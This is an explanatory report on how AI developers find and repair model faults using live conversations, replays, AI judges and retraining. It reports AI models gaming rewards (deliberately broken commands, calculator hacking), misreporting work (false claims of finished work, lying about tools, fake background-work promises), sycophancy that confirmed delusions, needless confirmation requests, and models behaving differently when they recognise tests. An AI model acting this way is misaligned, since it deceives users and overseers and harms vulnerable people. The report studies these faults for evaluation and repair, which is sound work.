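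A user's next message is more informative than a click. Users rephrase the request, point out a mistake, supply a correction or ask for something the answer left out. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a method that extracted over 170,000 such reactions from chats. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Very little of it was positive, and in chats from a website where people compare models, some of the praise encouraged a model to carry out harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

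Even a clear complaint may reflect only one person's wishes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the first recipe. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to sort complaints by whether they should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model labelled 48% as applying to everyone, and a human checker agreed with most of its labels. Training on the rest would impose some users' preferences on everyone.

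Edits show what users do with an answer. Cursor, which makes a code editor, records whether code written by its Composer model stays in the user's project and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Code that stays is probably useful, but it may contain an unnoticed bug. These records also omit edits the model avoided making. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. It also learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken commands. Cursor now counts those examples as failures.

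Acceptance rates have a similar weakness. A new version of Cursor's autocomplete model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accept almost the same number of suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The new version is better because it interrupts people less, but someone looking only at the acceptance rate would think it had become far more useful.

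Abandoned chats are the hardest signal to interpret, because users stop writing both when they have their answer and when they give up. A developer can check whether users return the following week, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from individual responses.

### AI judges of live conversations

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI uses worsening mood to choose which conversations to examine. Reasoning models, which she calls AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it for those in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. For each one, a judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quotes its evidence. Models then group the diagnoses by theme. Mood only guides the search and is not a training target,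 which is a sensible precaution because a model rewarded for keeping users cheerful would have an incentive to flatter them.

Conversations in which mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They are therefore a better place to search than a random sample, but most violations may still be elsewhere. For example, if mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up only about 10% of the conversations with violations.

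In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and complained that all their data was gone. A judge who saw only the request and the code could easily have missed the problem.

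In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could do neither the work nor the delivery as promised. The user waited for hours and asked where the work was, and ChatGPT eventually admitted that it could not work in the background. The judge inferred the falsehood from contradictions between ChatGPT's successive claims.

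To check the method, Sheahan compared the themes found for three successive models with what OpenAI already knew about them. Without a list of faults to look for, the judges found that GPT-5 was less colloquial than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These differences were large and well known, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the judges find subtle faults.

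A separate test compared judges of different strength on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Each judge scored the severity of every fault from 0 to 7. Agreement with human experts was highest for GPT-5, lower for the older o3 and lowest for o1. The stronger judges also had higher F1 scores, which reward finding more of the real faults and raising fewer false alarms. Letting a judge reason for longer also helped, but less than using a stronger judge. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released only about a year earlier, was probably too weak for this work. The test contained more faults than ordinary traffic does, so its scores do not show how many false alarms a judge would raise in normal use.

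Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that even a strong judge model can prefer an answer that still has the fault a user objected to. They took answers that users had objected to and had a model revise each one twice, once with the user's comment and once without. A larger model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one just 34% of the time.

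That figure is uncertain because a model also judged which revisions had fixed the fault, and its judgements matched those of human checkers only weakly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a cleaner test by planting errors in good answers, such as naming the wrong software library. In this test the judge's agreement with humans was strong, and it chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 81% for a smaller model's. A judge can evidently miss a mistake that a user has spotted, which is a good reason to show it the user's reaction, as OpenAI does.

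Other developers and academics also use models to describe faults and then group them. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) tests both steps against human annotations, with up to 40 faulty outputs from each dataset. Anthropic's tool Clio summarises groups of conversations on a much larger scale, so researchers don't need to read private transcripts. Sharma and colleagues used Clio on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

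The larger model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as having a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The small model discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that the researchers wanted to keep.

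### Replaying conversations before release

These methods find faults only after users have encountered them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) try to find them earlier by testing an unreleased model on real conversations.

The researchers begin with a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT conversations. They delete everything after each message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list of known faults. For every fault on the list, they write fixed instructions for a grading model, which counts how often the fault occurs in the replies. They use this rate to forecast how often the fault will occur after release. Once the new model is in use, they run the same graders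 on its real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search.

The simplest test was whether the forecast got the direction of change right. OpenAI's usual evaluation, Challenging Prompts, uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. Over three releases, the rate of disallowed content in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremist content,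 where its score was zero for every model. The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the replays correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

A harder test was whether the replays forecast better than simply assuming that each fault would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but their average error was no lower. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the fault's frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Developers most need to know about the large changes. However, they can't tell before release which categories will change, so they would have to act on all the forecasts, including those that are less accurate than assuming no change.

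The table shows six of the twenty categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
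| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Their worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. They predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but it more than tripled and ended up 21 times higher than predicted.

To find out why, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own live conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so most of any remaining difference had to come from the replay system. That system was the main source of the largest errors. Without the errors it introduced, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, which they have since corrected.

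Finding calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit found it when they later used that model to replay older conversations. They conclude that the method would have revealed the fault before release. This was the only new kind of misalignment they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the evidence that the audit can find new faults comes from a single, fairly common example.

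Typical forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the replay system and registered new ones about six weeks later. The new forecasts were not strictly made before release, but the researchers had not yet looked at the real rates, so they could not have fitted the forecasts to them.

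Agents are harder to replay because the files and websites they act on have since changed, and an untested model could damage live systems. To replay 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was 11.6% before the second model had this information.

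### When the model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also helps with evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by showing GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but in evaluations designed to reveal scheming, GPT-5.2's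 reasoning mentioned that it was in an evaluation 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Training can increase a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one RL run. Some alignment training also at least doubled it. If a developer repairs a fault and then sees better results on a conventional test, the fault may have become rarer, or the model may have become better at recognising the test.

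### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. Their estimates of how often faults would occur were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would do better on a given fault were correct 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

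A companion study by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covered five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but usually not to show whether a repair has halved a fault's rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and longer tasks than for other faults. The collection contains few conversations of that kind. Two thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

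WildChat prompts can also be used to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four developers to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the WildChat results ranked them in almost the same order. The agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception and sabotage of oversight. The researchers are unsure whether ordinary chats reveal something about a model's serious failings or whether common, minor faults largely determine Petri's overall scores as well. They also warn that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its own developer.

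### How many conversations a rare fault requires

If a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* conversations has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of containing no instance of it. This is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To have a 95% chance of at least one instance, the chance of none must be 0.05, so *np* must be about 3. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations therefore requires a sample of about 300,000. One that occurs once in 10 million requires about 30 million, and a sample of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing it.

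Seeing a fault once is much easier than measuring how often it occurs. If a developer repairs a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations and then finds no instances in 300,000 new ones, the repair looks complete. But a repair that only halved the rate would have a 22% chance of giving the same result.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses half the instances, the sample has to be twice as large. False alarms are a bigger problem, because almost every conversation lacks the fault. A judge that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 300,000, alongside the three real cases.

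Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard for new faults, assuming that their audit would detect a fault only if it appeared at least ten times and allowing for up to ten different new faults. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new faults that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. To find rarer faults, they suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting the estimated rate to account for this. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. However they are selected, old conversations will not reveal a fault that depends on an ability or tool that earlier models lacked.

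### What observation misses

Live traffic can show that a fault has become more common without showing why. In the rated Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase was gradual rather than a single jump at the release. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the rated sample.

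Replaying the same conversations with two models removes differences between users, so it can show that the new model caused a change, but not which part of its training was responsible. To explain ChatGPT's goblins, for example, OpenAI had to investigate its own reward signals.

Harms that users do not notice are especially likely to go undetected. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Among rated conversations, those with such signs received more approval than average. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values received approval well below average, often because the users had come to regret it. The true rates are probably higher, because users with regrets may never return to the chat to say so, and a study of single conversations cannot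 track them into the next one.

Privacy rules and technical limits also remove much of the traffic. For one of its analyses, Anthropic could check results by hand only on conversations users had chosen to share, such as those attached to bug reports, and these may differ from the rest. The main ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models and conversations with attached files. If a fault appears mainly when people upload long documents, replaying more of the remaining conversations will not reveal it.

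## What companies report about repairing live models

Companies seldom explain how they repaired a model that was already in use. OpenAI has done so in some detail for three faults in ChatGPT: flattering users after an update, giving bad answers to people in distress, and mentioning goblins too often. Journalists have investigated the flattery and clinicians have tested the answers to people in distress, so there is evidence from outside OpenAI on those two faults.

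### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI improves ChatGPT's models by testing many small post-training changes separately and then combining the promising ones in a single update. The GPT-4o update that reached all users on April 25, 2025 combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data. Users complained at once that the model flattered them. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). More seriously, OpenAI found that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

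The new reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one possible cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, if the primary signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.6, adding only one new signal leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4. A team testing the changes separately would therefore see no problem, but adding both signals would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2.

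OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not reported training the same update without the click reward, a test that would have settled whether the reward was the cause.

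OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy because none of them measured it. The company's evaluations of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new model to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people preferred the new version. They were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Yet OpenAI's own Model Spec has a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025). In *Moral hazard*, an opinion piece reprinted by DT Next, Adler says a sycophancy test costs under $10 in computing.

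The only warning came from staff who try out each model by hand. OpenAI says some of them thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries otherwise, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a team can quickly write a test for a named fault, which is also much harder to overrule than a vague unease. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the A/B results and released the update.

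OpenAI edited the system prompt and then rolled the model back, without retraining it. It described the restored model, the update from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore undid only the latest increase in sycophancy. OpenAI's two statements give no sycophancy rate for any version, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rollback reduced it.

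OpenAI's more lasting changes were to its procedures. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results are good.

### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper, the New York Times, later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

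OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the repair, which went live on October 3. The company first wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated the models' answers or gave advice. OpenAI then retrained the model but did not disclose the method or the amount of data. The clinicians' ideal answers are the kind of data SFT needs, and their ratings could supply preference pairs, but it is unclear how the company used either. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and moved some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

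The headline figure was a 65% to 80% fall in live-traffic responses that did not meet the new standard. It is one of three measurements, which used different conversations. One of the three also used a different starting point.

| Area | Fall in bad responses in live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in bad responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable responses on a hard test, August's GPT-5 and October's |
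|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The live-traffic estimates are closest to what users experience, but they are the hardest to make. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is rare enough for false alarms to be a serious problem. The company also published only the relative change, which doesn't show how much risk remains. A 65% fall could mean bad responses went from 30% of these conversations to about 10%, or from 1% to about 0.35%. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the fall to the new model together with other safeguards, so retraining may account for only part of it.

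The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses to challenging conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced as the default in August. If August's GPT-5 was an improvement, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, undesirable responses should have fallen more since GPT-4o than since August, but in all three areas they fell less. This may be because the conversations were different, but the clinicians may also have objected to answers that OpenAI's automated graders accept. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

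The rise from 27% to 92% looks the most impressive but needs the most caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, which favours any new model. If two models each failed in 10% of conversations, but in unrelated ones, then on a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score close to zero and the second about 90%, although neither is better. The improvement was probably real, since the live-traffic estimates and the clinicians also found one, but the test cannot show its size. The test also measures agreement with the guides OpenAI used to teach the model, so it would miss any mistake in those guides.

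Several outside groups have tested ChatGPT on similar conversations. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* collected data from three versions of ChatGPT on August 28 and 29, 2025, five weeks before the repair, so its results provide a baseline. Each version received 79 prompts containing psychotic symptoms and 79 ordinary ones, and blinded clinicians rated the answers. Psychiatric News reports that with the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic prompts than for the ordinary ones. With the paid default, GPT-5 Auto, they were about nine times higher. Running the same prompts on the October model would directly test OpenAI's claims.

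Other tests suggest partial progress. Psychiatrists at Stanford who worked with the nonprofit Common Sense Media in October found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but one of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the newer model could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* concludes that chatbots now respond much better to explicit talk of suicide but consistently miss warning signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. If so, companies' fixes have been narrow and have worked best on the problems that drew the most public pressure.

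eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes role-plays in which a psychiatrist and a psychologist posed as patients. When one claimed to be invincible and able to walk through traffic, ChatGPT-5 praised his "god-mode energy". A few role-plays cannot show how often this happens, and they count against the repair only if the clinicians were using a version from after October 3.

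OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) returns to the problem of long conversations. A request that looks harmless by itself may be alarming given what the user wrote an hour earlier, or in another chat the week before. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to take earlier warning signs into account. For risks that build up across separate chats, a specialised model also writes short notes on earlier statements relevant to safety, and ChatGPT receives these notes only when there is a serious concern. The notes supply missing information, which retraining cannot do if the model never sees the earlier chat.

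On internal tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. With the notes from other chats, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain errors. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

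An independent test reported by 404 Media also covered long conversations, using a 116-turn exchange with several models about the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest, unlike the newer GPT-5.2. This supports the view that OpenAI's models have improved, but too much changed between the two to credit any particular repair.

Some users found the safer GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The flattering GPT-4o update had done well on this kind of measure, so a company that retrains a model still has an incentive to make the next one more agreeable.

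### The goblins

OpenAI first looked into its models' verbal tics in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed. The increase was much more obvious with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

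The decisive clue was that the "Nerdy" personality produced two thirds of the goblin mentions in only 2.5% of responses, which made goblins about 78 times as common per response with it as without it. The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had written to the same task during RL. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

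OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt went from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might go from 0.01% to 0.05%. Most mentions would still come from the Nerdy personality, but a user who had never selected it would see five times as many as before.

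Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit spreads this way. They used SFT to teach two small open models four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins. They ran each training run under one of 15 system prompts, then tested the resulting 120 models under other prompts. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B the habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. When they used a prompt for a playful mentor, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, at a rate about 62 percentage points higher than under the rest. In general, the more a prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its usual state, the less the habit spread (the average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other).

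By this account, most goblin mentions should have stayed within a distinctive personality such as Nerdy, and in absolute terms they did. Zhao and colleagues also found a reason why this confinement may weaken over time. After a round of goblin training with no system prompt, the models generalised more widely from later training, even when it was about something else. When sycophancy was taught under particular prompts, the gap between those prompts and others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a habit that one round would have confined may spread in the next. However, the experiments used SFT on small models, and OpenAI's goblins came from RL, so this explanation is possible but untested.

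Once goblins had appeared in the model's answers, training on those answers could pass the habit on. Developers often save answers that a model wrote during RL and use them as examples for SFT, which also teaches any accidental tics. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Preference data can also teach a tic that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

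This loop makes a flaw persistent. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a tic and the developer trains the next model on a representative sample of those answers. The next model will also produce the tic in about 1% of its answers, even if no reward favours it any longer. If answers with the tic are one and a half times as likely as others to be selected for training, their share reaches about 7% after five rounds. Removing the faulty reward therefore stops the growth, but the developer also has to clean the data to remove the existing examples.

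After retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. These training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added the instruction to the Codex prompt.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's published measurements whether the retraining worked. Mentions by GPT-5.4 fell when the company retired Nerdy, but that personality was responsible for two thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would have removed about that share without any change to the weights. The proper test would be to measure a model trained from the start without the reward and on filtered data, but the company's account includes no figures for such a model. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics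 in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 1, 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer.

To prevent the spread, Zhao and colleagues tested a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model. Llama then mentioned goblins in 64.0% of answers under the training prompt but only 6.1% under others. Mixing the original model's own answers into the training data worked about as well. This is easier to use, but those answers would also contain any tic the original model already had, which is a weakness given the feedback loop.

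### Anthropic's repair of relationship advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a comparable account of its model Claude. Researchers used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. For example, it might agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The rate was higher for spirituality, at 38%, but Anthropic started with relationships because those questions were more common and produced the most sycophantic conversations overall.

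The researchers then looked for what triggered the sycophancy. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did (18% against 9%). Anthropic built synthetic scenarios from the typical forms of pushback, such as giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers for each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The training examples came from the model itself, but the grades were meant to keep it from relearning its old behaviour.

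The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue these conversations as though it had written the earlier replies. This is harder than starting a new conversation because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of personal advice. As with OpenAI's hard tests, choosing conversations where older models failed may exaggerate the newer model's improvement.

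The main weakness, as Anthropic acknowledges, is that it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed. Many things change between one Claude model and the next, and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the data for comparison. The cause of the improvement outside relationships is also uncertain. It might be transfer from the relationship scenarios, or some other change might have made Claude franker about everything.

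### What a company's own account can establish

These accounts give better evidence about what caused a fault than about whether the repair worked. OpenAI's goblin audit compared answers to the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain why answers that mentioned creatures received higher rewards. No comparison of similar quality supports any of the repairs. Training a copy without the repair for comparison is expensive for the largest models, and a company in a hurry to protect users has little reason to deploy that copy.

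OpenAI's figures for the October 2025 update are hard to interpret without such a control. In the system card addendum, results improved for eight of the nine kinds of disallowed content tested that were unrelated to mental health. Failures on sexual exploitation fell by 58%, from 21.5% to 9.0%. Failures on the two existing self-harm tests, which were directly relevant to the repair, fell by only 47% and 44%. Either training on distress made the model more careful in general, or OpenAI changed something else in the same update, in which case some of the improvement on self-harm may have nothing to do with the clinicians' work.

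It is also unclear whether the mental health training harmed the model's other abilities. On a test of about 4,000 factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% between the August and October models, and the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, and the figures don't show whether the training caused them.

Another problem with the live-traffic comparison is that users and their questions change from month to month. Replaying the same conversations with both models would have avoided this.

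A company that measures its own repair decides what counts as a bad answer and chooses the grader, the baseline and the figures to publish. Adler complains that OpenAI gave the share of users showing signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts without any earlier figures for comparison. That is a fair complaint about those figures, although OpenAI did compare the quality of its responses with August's. Adler wants companies to publish regular reports, perhaps every quarter. Such reports would also make it harder for companies to publish only their successes.

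Outsiders could check many repairs simply by running the same prompts on the old and new versions, but only if they can tell the versions apart. The Chinese company Xiaomi released its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026 and replaced it three days later with a version that was less prone to repeating the same tool call. Xiaomi disclosed the change and the exact hour it happened, but Wu and colleagues point out that the service kept the same name. A tester who had not recorded the time of each request could have mixed up results from before and after the repair.

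## Experiments that repair a known flaw

Researchers who work with open models can compare a repaired copy of a model with an unrepaired one, a comparison missing from the companies' accounts. They can also train separate copies with SFT and DPO on the same examples to see what each method contributes. The outcome depends heavily on the examples, so it matters how a developer makes them.

### Turning a logged failure into training data

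Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model correctly says Canberra. The user says they think it is Sydney, and the model apologises and agrees. To make a preference pair from this log, a developer uses the conversation up to the apology as the prompt and marks the apology as the rejected answer. The chosen answer changes as little as possible. It keeps the model's usual tone and length but repeats that the capital is Canberra, perhaps adding that Sydney is the larger city. For SFT, the developer uses the same prompt and chosen answer and leaves out the apology.

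Each corrected answer should differ only slightly from the failed one, because DPO reinforces any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers. If the corrections are all longer or more formal than the failures, the model will also learn to write longer or more formal answers. But small corrections can increase the risk of likelihood displacement, which is a good reason to add an SFT term to the loss.

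A model can correct its own answers with hints from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues, who built the reversed pairs described earlier, sampled three answers from a small Qwen model for each of 2,000 prompts with checkable conditions, such as a required keyword. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some of the conditions but not all. A stronger model described what was wrong with each of these, and the Qwen model used the description to rewrite its answer. They kept a rewrite only if it met every condition, which left 1,443 pairs with chosen answers in the model's own style. Building the dataset took about 2,500 calls to the stronger model, and a DPO run took about 12 minutes on eight graphics processors.

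One pair teaches a model very little, so the developer adds variants with other questions and other ways of objecting. But if the user is wrong in every example, the model can fit the data perfectly by never changing its answer. The dataset therefore also needs examples in which the right response is to agree or to change the answer.

| Conversation so far | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
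| The model has said Canberra. The user thinks it is Sydney but gives no reason. | Stays with Canberra and briefly explains | Apologises and switches to Sydney |
| The model has wrongly said Sydney. The user quotes an encyclopedia entry on Canberra. | Admits the mistake and says Canberra | Insists on Sydney |
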